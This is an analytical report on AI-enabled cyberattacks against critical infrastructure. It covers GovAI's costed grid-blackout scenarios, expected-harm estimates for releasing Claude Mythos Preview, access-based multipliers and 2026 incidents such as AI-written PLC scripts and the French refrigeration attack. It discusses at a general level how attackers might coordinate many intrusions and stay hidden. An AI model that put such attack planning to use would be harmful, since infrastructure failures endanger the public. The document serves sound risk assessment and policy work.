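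The longer variant in Business Blackout is almost the same size as the GovAI attack. Its 93 million people and 8.08 outage-days make about 751 million person-days. In 2015 dollars, the direct losses are $173 per person-day (more than $230 at today's prices), and the lost output over five years is $724 per person-day. An analyst could therefore describe much the same blackout as a $100 billion attack or a $544 billion one. GovAI's figure is much closer to the direct losses, which suggests it leaves out most of the long-term effects Lloyd's counted.

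This difference affects how plausible a $100 billion attack looks. An attack that cut off service to 20 million people for a week would still be enormous, but at $724 per person-day it would be enough to reach $100 billion. At the lower figure, the attack would have to cut off 100 million people for a week.

GovAI describes its scenario as four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a multiple of about that size. That attack caused at most 140,000 person-days of lost power, with about 560,000 people cut off for six hours. The GovAI scenario is 5,000 times as large because it affects 178 times as many people for 28 times as long. The multiple rises to about 12,400 if each of the 225,000 Ukrainian customer accounts is counted as one person, as in UK Construction Media. Both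 multiples round to four orders of magnitude.

The same arithmetic works for other amounts of damage, if the cost stays at $143 per person-day.

| Damage | Person-days | One way to reach it | Compared with Ukraine in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7 million | 1 million people for a week | 50 times |
| $10 billion | 70 million | 10 million people for a week | 500 times |
| $100 billion | 700 million | 100 million people for a week | 5,000 times |
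| $1 trillion | 7 billion | Everyone in the United States for three weeks | 50,000 times |

In practice, the cost per person-day would vary. The Austrian survey values suggest that businesses lose more per hour in a short outage than in a long one, so an attacker might cause $10 billion in losses with fewer than 70 million person-days of outage.

### Why the attack would be hard to carry out

Cutting the power doesn't ensure that it stays off for a week, as the quick recovery in Ukraine showed. GovAI examines two ways an attack might cause a much longer outage. In one, the attackers physically damage critical equipment, so operators can't restore full service until they repair or replace it. In the other, they trigger a cascading blackout, in which the failure of some parts of the grid causes others to fail, and they then stop operators from restoring power.

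The study finds that no single technical obstacle rules out either approach. The main limit appears to be organisational, because attackers would have to combine many skills in operations against dozens or hundreds of targets. This is a problem for capability thresholds based on one skill, such as exploit writing. Testing whether a model can manage many operations at once, and keep them all hidden until the right time, would be more informative.

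Others consider a large blackout easier to cause. In Lloyd's scenario, a relatively small team causes widespread damage, although Lloyd's also stresses that attackers face practical limits. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, doubts that utilities' security measures would stop a determined and capable adversary. But getting into some utilities is only the first part of the GovAI attack. The disagreement is mostly about whether attackers could repeat their success at enough places. The Ukrainian attack hit three regional distributors, so it is weak evidence on that question.

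### Whether to set the trigger at $10 billion

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason to adopt costly safeguards aimed specifically at preventing it. One such safeguard might be withholding a model from the public only because it could help someone attack the grid. GovAI's reasons differ for two kinds of attacker.

Less skilled attackers would need a model to provide most of the capabilities of a leading state's hacking organisation, including coordination. According to GovAI, a model that capable would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. Its developer should already have strong safeguards because of those risks, so a separate threshold for grid attacks would add little.

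Top-tier states may already be able to carry out the attack without AI. Outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, and a better model wouldn't remove that. Making the attack easier for them would therefore have an unclear effect on the risk, and denying a model to a state that can already black out half the country but chooses not to would prevent very little.

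GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier than a larger one, so it may be a better basis for a threshold. At $143 per person-day, it would mean cutting off 10 million people for a week, which should require far fewer simultaneous operations. A group with some skill but without a state's resources might manage it with a model's help, so safeguards on the model could make a real difference. A state that carried out such an attack might also expect weaker retaliation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an attacker who wants to be able to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without triggering "unequivocal retaliation". That attack cuts off power to about 1 million customers. At GovAI's rate, and with 2.5 people per account, the outage would have to last more than eight days to cause $3 billion in losses.

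The lower figure also has a precedent, since the White House estimated that NotPetya cost about $10 billion. No known cyberattack has come close to $100 billion. But NotPetya didn't do its damage through a blackout, and a $10 billion blackout would be about 500 times as large as the Ukrainian one, so a threshold at that level isn't based on experience with power grids either.

More models would reach a lower trigger, and sooner. Developers would then restrict some models that might never have contributed to an attack, and defenders would lose access to them too. GovAI suggests only that $10 billion grid attacks may provide more useful thresholds. Whether they do depends on how much a model adds to the chance of such an attack, and a single scenario isn't enough to estimate that.

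The argument about states is the easiest part to dispute. It assumes that states hold back outside active conflict, but the attack Jen Easterly described to Congress would take place during a major conflict with China, when fear of starting a war would no longer apply. GovAI can answer that a leading state may already be able to carry out such an attack in wartime, but this is uncertain. If such a state can currently black out one region but not several, a model that coordinates many operations could make a large difference in a war. The argument is also weaker for states with capable hackers but without top-tier resources, since a model might give them an ability they lack and some of them might be more willing to use it.

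Restraint also depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could help attackers hide their identity, which would weaken the threat of retaliation and could make attacks more likely. In the Business Blackout scenario, investigators never positively identify the attackers. But an attack on a hundred targets would leave more evidence than an attack on one, and a government at war might retaliate without waiting for proof.

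It is also unclear how much damage would provoke retaliation. The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario limit their operation partly to avoid "all out war" with the United States, but still black out an area with 93 million people. Participants in the RAND exercise discussed war after an attack that had killed 26 people. A state can't be sure an opponent would tolerate a $10 billion attack, so fear of retaliation may deter attacks of that size too. This supports GovAI's view of states but weakens the case that a $10 billion threshold would catch many more states.

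GovAI rejects the $100 billion scenario as a trigger but wants to keep it as a way to understand the wider range of risks to critical infrastructure, including smaller attacks. Working through the large attack means asking which equipment is hard to replace, how operators would restart the grid and how many utilities depend on the same software. The answers also help in planning for a blackout affecting 10 million people. Measures such as stocking spare equipment and practising recovery would also be useful after a storm, so they can be justified without a $100 billion cyberattack.

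The lessons about AI may not apply as easily to smaller attacks. If coordination is the main obstacle to the largest attack but matters much less in a smaller one, the smaller attack may depend on a technical skill that a model could supply. A developer that studied only the $100 billion case could then test for the wrong ability. It would need to analyse the $10 billion attack separately, including who would attempt it and which steps they can't yet do without a model.

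OpenAI's minimum for severe harm is about $200 billion, which at GovAI's rate would be the damage from 100 million people losing power for two weeks. By GovAI's reasoning, a grid attack of that size would be an even worse trigger than the $100 billion one. But OpenAI's definition isn't limited to a single incident, so twenty separate $10 billion attacks would reach the same total.

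## Estimating the extra harm per year from releasing a model

A costed scenario gives the damage from one attack. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model also needs to know how often such attacks would happen and how many would happen only because of the model. Expected-harm models combine these into one figure, usually in dollars per year. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used this approach to estimate that offering Claude Mythos Preview to the public would add about $68 billion a year to global losses from cyberattacks. Almost all of that would come from fraud, ransomware and data theft. Disruption of critical infrastructure would account for about $7 million, or one ten-thousandth of the total.

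### Attempts, success and damage

Expected harm is the number of attempts in a year (*N*), multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the damage per success (*h*):

expected harm = N × P × h

Suppose criminals try to shut down hospitals 200 times a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $20 million in damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raised the number of attempts to 240 and the success rate to 6 percent, the expected harm would be $288 million a year. The extra harm from releasing the model would be $88 million a year, because the other $200 million was expected without it. AI could also raise the damage per success, for example by helping attackers find and delete a hospital's backups.

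Analysts do this subtraction for each type of attack and add up the results:

added harm = sum of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

An attacker usually has to complete every stage, as on the UK's cyber ranges, so *P* is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. In one example from Anterola and colleagues, an attack on a company network has seven uncertain stages, with chances of 60, 50, 70, 65, 90, 85 and 80 percent, so the whole attack succeeds only 8.4 percent of the time. If AI raised the 50 percent stage to 75 percent and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise by half, to about 12.5 percent.

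Attackers can get through some stages in more than one way. An attacker who can get in either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw fails only if both methods fail. If the first works 40 percent of the time, the second works 30 percent of the time, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58 percent.

Each stage's success rate should be calculated only from attacks that got through the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who always complete both stages of an attack, and the other half are beginners who always fail at both. Each stage has an average success rate of 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. But 50 percent of attacks actually succeed, because everyone who gets past the first stage is an expert. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this kind of link between stages.

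### Where the numbers come from

Attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, so analysts have to estimate most of the terms in the formula. The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI and several other institutions. They listed combinations of attacker, target and method, then chose nine scenarios that were realistic, distinct and likely to become worse with AI, favouring types of attack that had been common in the past. The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. In the two that involve critical infrastructure, a highly capable group breaks into the office network of a small or large facility, moves to its operational technology and sabotages it.

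The researchers divided the attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. To estimate success rates without AI, they used incident reports, police data and security companies' records, mostly from years when AI gave attackers little help. They then linked each uncertain quantity to one of two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. Experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

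Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 estimates from each expert, a discussion and a second round of estimates. For the other eight scenarios, including both infrastructure ones, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible yearly losses for each scenario.

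With the best AI available in October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used in the estimates without AI. In every scenario, expected harm was higher with an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks than with the 2025 AI. No single term explained the increases, so AI seemed to help with both the number and the quality of attacks.

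More capable AI drew more attackers towards large infrastructure facilities, relative to small ones, but successful attacks increased less at the large ones. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits, while AI that solved every Cybench task probably could. AI is now much closer to that level. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as a measure because scores had reached about 93 percent.

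The simulated experts' reliability is hard to judge. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare them with human experts, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. If the simulated experts were similarly cautious in the two infrastructure scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low. The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities, and one apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

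The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody carries out yet. If amateurs never attack a uranium plant's control systems today, the number of attempts without AI is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. The researchers would have to choose an absolute number of attempts with almost nothing to base it on.

### Revising an estimate when new evidence arrives

A developer learns more about a model during testing and after release, so a fixed estimate soon goes out of date. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. When evidence changes one probability, the developer can use the network to update the others.

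For example, suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a model can write expert-level attack code. They give it a test that models with this ability pass 90 percent of the time and other models pass 30 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to about 43 percent:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

If an attack succeeds 10 percent of the time with such a model and 4 percent without one, the estimated success rate rises from 5.2 to 6.6 percent.

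The SaferAI researchers also used Bayesian networks, but simple ones in which each stage depends only on the benchmark score and the stage before it. These can be used to calculate the chance of a successful attack, but not to answer most other questions. Jackson and colleagues want a network that also works backwards from an outcome to its likely causes, includes defenders' countermeasures, and shows which change in AI ability or defence would affect the risk most. Where data are missing, experts could supply probabilities, weighted by their confidence, and real data would gradually outweigh these estimates.

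One illustration of the approach uses phishing, for which there is more evidence than for most attacks. In one experiment, 54 percent of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written. The rate was the same for messages by human experts and 12 percent for ordinary phishing messages. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as five years earlier. A network could treat the click rate and the number of attacks as separate variables, which is useful because AI is only one possible reason for the increase in attacks.

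The phishing example shows how to choose the variables but is not a finished estimate of harm. Jackson and colleagues concede that there may not be enough data to estimate the probabilities in a complex network, and that someone has to keep updating its structure as attackers change their methods. Because successful attacks on infrastructure are rare, experts would have to supply most of those probabilities for years to come.

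### The $500 billion baseline

Anterola and colleagues start from the total harm that cyberattacks do each year without AI, which they put at $500 billion. The figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which gives a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides the total into about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

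The loss figures come mainly from surveys of American individuals and British businesses, scaled up to the whole world, although people in other countries may lose more or less than Americans. The worldwide total also leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Surveys include victims who never go to the police, so they give much higher totals than reported crime does. The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with total losses of $16.6 billion.

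Because the baseline is so large, even a very small increase exceeds the limits that people usually propose. An increase of 0.2 percent is $1 billion a year, and 2 percent is $10 billion. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, a question on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the baseline is over $1 trillion, anything that makes attackers 1 percent more productive does more than $10 billion of damage a year, which would seem to justify banning many ordinary improvements to software.

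One reply is that useful software also brings benefits, and a release decision should weigh them against the damage. This is reasonable, but it means that a limit on added harm can't settle the decision by itself. Another possible reply is that $1 billion is too low a limit for a worldwide yearly total, even if it is a reasonable limit for one attack.

### How Mythos Preview reaches $67.9 billion

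Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, in five tiers of increasing attacker skill. For each type, they estimate how many extra attempts people would make if Mythos Preview were public, and how many of those would succeed. In the case of password phishing, they start with 80 million attempts a year and assume 20 percent more, of which 12 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each:

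80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

| Tier | Types of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by public access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Password phishing; ready-made malicious software | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | Email fraud against businesses; ransomware against small businesses | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
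| 4 | Zero-day attacks on well-protected organisations; attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure; national-scale break-ins | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| | Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The two lowest tiers account for 73 percent of the added harm. Mythos Preview's unusual hacking abilities matter mainly in the third tier, where the paper assumes that 60 percent of extra attempts succeed, based on the model's score of 6 in 10 on the UK's simulated corporate network. That network had no active defenders, so the rate is probably too high for real companies. The paper's own stage-by-stage estimate for such attacks is 8.4 percent, and it does not reconcile the two figures. At 8.4 percent, the third tier would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

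On the other hand, the calculation lowers the estimate by counting only the extra attempts, as if attackers who were already active would gain nothing from the model. If everyone in the first three tiers achieved the success rates assumed for the extra attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

The $67.9 billion total is also hard to apply to a particular release because it is measured against a world without AI. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated network would add $49.9 billion a year in harm, and GPT-5.5, which was already public, would add $55.9 billion. A developer could argue that releasing Mythos Preview would add only $12 billion more. Jackson and colleagues warn that if each developer measures its model only against earlier AI, every release can look acceptable while the total harm keeps growing. The $12 billion is useful for judging one company's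 decision, and the $67.9 billion for judging the effect of public access to such models in general.

### From public access to a 1.5 percent target

The harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues assign a multiplier of 1 to public access through the developer's servers and 2 to open-weight release, because open weights let users remove the safeguards, retrain the model and build it into automated tools. The multiplier for vetted access varies by tier.

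| Who can use the model | Multiplier, tier 1 | Multiplier, tier 3 | Multiplier, tier 5 | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, as an open-weight model | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

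The authors then calculate how much exposure a developer could allow and still keep the added harm below $1 billion a year:

largest acceptable exposure = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5 percent

If 1.5 percent of the harm under public access is $1 billion, the full amount is $1 billion ÷ 0.015, or about $67 billion. The difference from $67.9 billion comes from rounding. To stay within the $1 billion limit, a developer would have to prevent 98.5 percent of the added harm, but the safety filters in the table prevent only about 42 percent. For a limit of $500 million, the acceptable exposure is about 0.74 percent.

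These percentages depend on the baseline. With a baseline of $100 billion, public access would add $13.6 billion a year and the acceptable exposure would be 7.4 percent. With a baseline of $1 trillion, the acceptable exposure would be 0.74 percent. The paper's most confident conclusion is that unrestricted public access would add more than the $1 billion limit, since that holds across the whole range. The paper doesn't express the same confidence about vetted access, which stays below the limit only because the multipliers chosen for it are very small. Those multipliers are the paper's own assumptions, given without a source. The paper describes the 1.5 percent as a target for auditors to check, and real vetting may or may not meet it.

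Their formula for the multiplier does show what an auditor would need to measure:

exposure = access × ability kept × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage

The first four terms are the share of attackers who get in, how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave them, how many attempts they can make, and how often monitoring misses them. Because these terms multiply, several mediocre safeguards can together provide strong protection. If each term is 35 percent, the product is 1.5 percent. Leakage, for example through a stolen copy of the model, is added to this product. Leakage of 1.5 percent would use up the whole allowance by itself, however careful the vetting is.

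### Why infrastructure almost disappears from the total

Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI there would be 60 attempted attacks on infrastructure a year, of which 10 percent would succeed and cost $3 billion each. These six successful attacks make up infrastructure's $18 billion share of the $500 billion total. If they were blackouts that cost $143 per person per day, like the $100 billion blackout, each would leave 3 million people without power for a week and would be about 150 times as large as the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Nothing in the public record resembles this. They explain that they chose the ten sets of values to add up to $500 billion, so the values are not independent estimates.

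They then assume that public access to Mythos Preview would lead to 2 percent more attempts on infrastructure, or 1.2 a year, and that one in 500 of those would succeed. This gives one extra successful attack about every 417 years, or an average of $7.2 million in harm a year. They reason that the model would attract less skilled attackers, most of whom would fail. They don't expect it to help state-level groups much, because those groups' operations depend on rare access to targets and staying hidden for a long time.

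This leaves out the skilled groups that already attack infrastructure. If the model raised their success rate from 10 to 11 percent, the authors' baseline would give another 0.6 successful attacks a year and $1.8 billion in added harm, 250 times the published figure. With a more realistic baseline of one $3 billion attack every ten years, the same relative improvement would add $30 million a year. The authors rate their assumptions about the top two tiers as unimportant because those tiers contribute so little to the total. But the contribution is small because of those assumptions, so it can't show that the assumptions are unimportant.

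*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives much larger yearly estimates for destructive software that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, and could reach infrastructure. Halstead and Righetti estimate capability, willingness and damage separately, using past cases and a small survey of security experts and forecasters. They conclude that worms would plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful kind of exploit. Anterola and colleagues estimate only $0.24 billion for the whole fourth tier. The estimates don't contradict each other, because Halstead and Righetti suppose that AI provides this ability and don't predict that it will, but they show that damage from rare, expensive attacks could rise sharply if it did.

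The $1 billion limit in the California and New York laws applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for millions of mostly small ones. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a reference point. In their calculation, only the two types of attack in the top tier cost more than $1 billion on average per successful attack. Together they add about $10 million a year, and an extra attack of either type would happen roughly once in 380 years. The calculation therefore gives no reason to think that releasing the model would cause a catastrophe as the laws define it.

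The SaferAI researchers point out that for rare disasters, a decision-maker may want to know the chance that losses will exceed a certain amount. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of this kind from 272 experts. They estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, treated as one category, would cause catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical countermeasures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Because the category includes biological weapons, the estimate can't be compared with a figure for cyberattacks alone. It also doesn't show how much any one model contributes.

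### What defenders could take off the total

Anterola and colleagues also do not subtract the harm that defenders prevent by using the same models. To test how much this matters, they assume that AI-aided defence removes half or all of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, where they believe such defence is most advanced. The total falls to $43.1 billion if defence removes half of that harm, and to about $18.25 billion if it removes all of it, which is still far above $1 billion.

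Even that test is limited, because it counts only the AI-added harm that defenders could prevent. They could also use AI to prevent attacks that would have happened without it. If they prevented 14 percent of the $500 billion baseline, they would save slightly more than the calculated gain to attackers. Nobody has shown that they could, but a calculation of total harm needs an estimate for both attackers and defenders.

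The calculation may also count some losses twice, because it treats password theft and ransomware as separate even when one causes the other. For example, a gang that steals passwords may sell them to another gang, which uses them in a ransomware attack. And a fifth of the baseline is spending on defence, which wouldn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of attacks.

### Use in release decisions

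No developer or government appears to have published a release decision based on an expected-harm estimate. OpenAI gave no such figure when it released Astra, and the Commerce Department gave none when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though either may have made an estimate privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that several companies map how attackers might use their models and design tests accordingly, but they can do this without estimating the yearly damage.

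Researchers say their estimates aren't ready for this use either. Anterola and colleagues say that nobody should use their values in release decisions without independent validation, and the SaferAI researchers advise against relying on their exact numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research that gives risk estimates for the most advanced AI. It adds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains examples of such estimates, but that developers lack specific guidance on presenting them without hiding the uncertainty. At least one developer, OpenAI, has removed a numerical threshold from its framework, for unknown reasons. Jackson and colleagues note that an early version suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks.

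Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the UK's simulated corporate network from start to finish under fixed test conditions. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar total. To avoid acting on one lucky attempt, they would wait until the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the statistical method they chose, however, a single success meets that condition, so one lucky attempt could still trigger the requirement.

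The main argument for using expected-harm models now is that people can use them to find out what they disagree about. The SaferAI researchers compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, industries that took decades to develop reliable numerical risk assessments and learned partly from early assessments that were wrong. In the dispute over Fable 5, the formula could have shown whether Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage they would do.

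## Does AI make one catastrophic attack likelier, or many smaller ones?

Researchers disagree about how much AI will help people who attack power grids. Anterola and colleagues assumed that public access to Claude Mythos Preview would barely help them. Some researchers think AI will remove the limits that have kept cyberattacks brief and local, which would make a catastrophe much likelier. Others expect familiar attacks to become faster and more numerous, but doubt that anyone will soon be able to disrupt dozens or hundreds of well-protected sites at once. The incidents of 2026 fit the second view better, although they show how small attacks could combine into a large one.

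### Why most cyberattacks have been brief and local

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026) that AI could turn cyberattacks into weapons comparable to bombs. They start by noting that past cyberattacks have had modest results. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, its hackers tried to cripple communications and energy networks, but they did limited damage and Ukraine recovered quickly. The scholar Lennart Maschmeyer explains such results by a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which attackers who gain more of one usually lose some of the other two. Intruders who hurry have less time to learn how a power station's equipment works, so they may do little damage or lose control of the attack.

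Keeping access is also difficult. A group that wants to black out many utilities at once has to break into each one in advance, and a routine software update or password change can shut it out. Suppose a group has access to 100 utilities and each week loses access to 2 percent of those remaining. After six months it has access to about 59.

Bahrami and colleagues blame these problems on the limits of human staff. An AI system could check every foothold continuously, find a new way in when one closed, and adapt the attack when the target changed. It might then strike again before the victim had recovered, so outages that used to end within hours would last for weeks.

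Bahrami and colleagues offer mostly indirect evidence. They describe a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam. Anthropic, which discovered the campaign, judged that the group was collecting intelligence. They also discuss two attacks on Iran, which they attribute to Israel, that disabled about 80 percent of the country's petrol stations in 2021 and about 70 percent in 2023. Those attacks show that a capable state can disrupt a national service twice, but Bahrami and colleagues don't document any use of AI in them. They acknowledge that there is no complete public example of an AI-enabled campaign on a strategic scale.

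The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, argues that an AI that could carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure by itself could be a "superweapon" that threatens harm comparable to nuclear weapons. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI research company Elicit, thinks AI-powered attacks could plausibly hit power, banking, internet or water systems within a year. He hasn't presented evidence that this will happen, as Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* points out.

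CISA describes a smaller change in its 30 November alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. According to MeriTalk, CISA wrote that these tools let attackers target more organisations by more routes, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. In August, security experts interviewed for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) similarly said that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment.

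Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) explains that the tools also sacrifice stealth for speed. This matters little to a criminal who steals data within minutes, but a group preparing to black out 100 utilities has to stay hidden at all of them. If each intrusion had an independent 1 percent chance per week of being noticed, the group would have only about a 2 percent chance of staying hidden at all 100 for four weeks. One discovery could prompt a warning to the other utilities. AI might therefore help a group regain lost access while making the whole operation easier to detect. GovAI's study of the grid found that the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack was organisational, and faster break-ins don't remove that obstacle.

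### What happened in 2026

In the main public cases from 2026, attackers either disrupted physical services or demonstrably used AI, but not both.

| When | Target | Reported effect | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | US water and wastewater systems | Low water pressure, some flooding, notices to boil water | Suspected, not confirmed |
| July | A small British power plant | Closed for four days | Suspected, not confirmed |
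| August | Siemens controllers in the United States | Scanning and testing, with no damage reported | Attackers used AI to write scripts, according to US agencies |
| October | Refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets | Spoiled food, damaged equipment, some fires | None confirmed |
| October | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | Espionage | AI agents automated much of the operation |
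| November | US government bodies and infrastructure operators | "Numerous incidents", with no count | AI tools involved in all of them |

The strongest official evidence of AI in attacks on operational technology comes from advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August 2026. PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The attackers use internet scanning services to find controllers that anyone can reach online. They exploit default passwords and known flaws, then run AI-written scripts that can read and change a controller's memory and program. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring software.

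The agencies judge that the attackers are probably preparing for later disruption. They warn of equipment damage and accidents but don't report any. Siemens said the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie. The agencies write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts, but they don't explain how they identified the AI-written code or how long a person would have taken to write it.

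The lack of damage may not last. Brian Proctor, whose company tests the security of industrial systems, said in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) that the activity is the first half of a disruptive operation and that the second half takes little effort. That is plausible for a single pump, but to deprive a whole region of water, attackers would still need to control many sites at about the same time.

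AI's part in the July attacks on American water systems is much less certain. Sources differ even on the number of victims, with counts ranging from more than 30 utilities to the Center for AI Safety's more than 100 facilities. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* reports that US government sources traced the activity to Tehran. The Center for AI Safety links the attacks to AI through the August advisory, which covers a type of controller that Sabin says played a key role in them. But the agencies did not name the group behind the AI-written scripts, and a shared type of target doesn't prove that the same group or tools were involved.

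The Center for AI Safety also cites a more general argument from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Each water system serves relatively few people, so attacking them one at a time used to be too much work for the disruption it caused. If AI automates most of the steps, attackers can try to attack many systems at once. This explains well why small utilities might suffer more attacks, but a national water crisis would require many of those attempts to succeed and the effects to last.

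The British power plant shows that an incident can sound serious and affect almost nobody. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) relays The Telegraph's report that the plant closed for four days in July. Energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator". A government source told The Telegraph that the plant was far below the size at which operators must report such incidents. The rest of the grid replaced the lost electricity, so there were probably zero person-days without power. The Center for AI Safety reports a suspicion that the hackers used AI here too, based on the same indirect evidence as for the American water systems.

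### One vendor, hundreds of supermarkets

The French attack is better evidence that one operation can disrupt hundreds of places at once, but nobody has confirmed that it used AI. On the night of 11 October, attackers took control of refrigeration systems and started defrost cycles that heated some units to 50°C for about six hours. Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer of the controllers, told AFP that most were older products that no longer received security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). François Deruty, a former operations director at France's cybersecurity agency, thought the culprit could be anyone from a state to a disgruntled student.

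The total of about 700 stores comes from the Los Angeles Times article *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). The chains' own counts differ. Intermarché gave one publication a figure of 150 stores, while AFP reported at least 300, including its Netto shops. The company's loss estimate also rose within days, from "at least thousands of euros" to "tens of millions of euros".

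A rough check supports the higher figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* cites a report that two stores together lost €270,000 in goods. At that rate, 300 Intermarché stores would have lost about €40 million, and all 700 stores about €95 million, or $106 million. These totals exclude fires and broken equipment, and the two stores may not be typical. By this estimate, the attack cost about a tenth of $1 billion, though it hit hundreds of sites overnight.

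The damage might have been several times worse. On 19 August, a scan found 3,726 controllers of one Danfoss model reachable from the internet. If each was in a separate store that lost €135,000, the total would be about €503 million ($563 million). That would still be below the $1 billion threshold in California and New York law, although a food shortage caused by so many closures could add to the cost.

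The attackers returned to the same kind of target, or others imitated them. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in early November hackers tampered with refrigeration at dozens of European grocery stores in one night, and that French blood banks were also affected. Sabin found no clear evidence of AI in the refrigeration attacks, and a rise in physical sabotage could have other causes. In August, Britain's NCSC warned that hackers were increasingly trying to cause physical disruption and linked this partly to geopolitical instability, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers hit French supermarkets in attack disabling fridges*.

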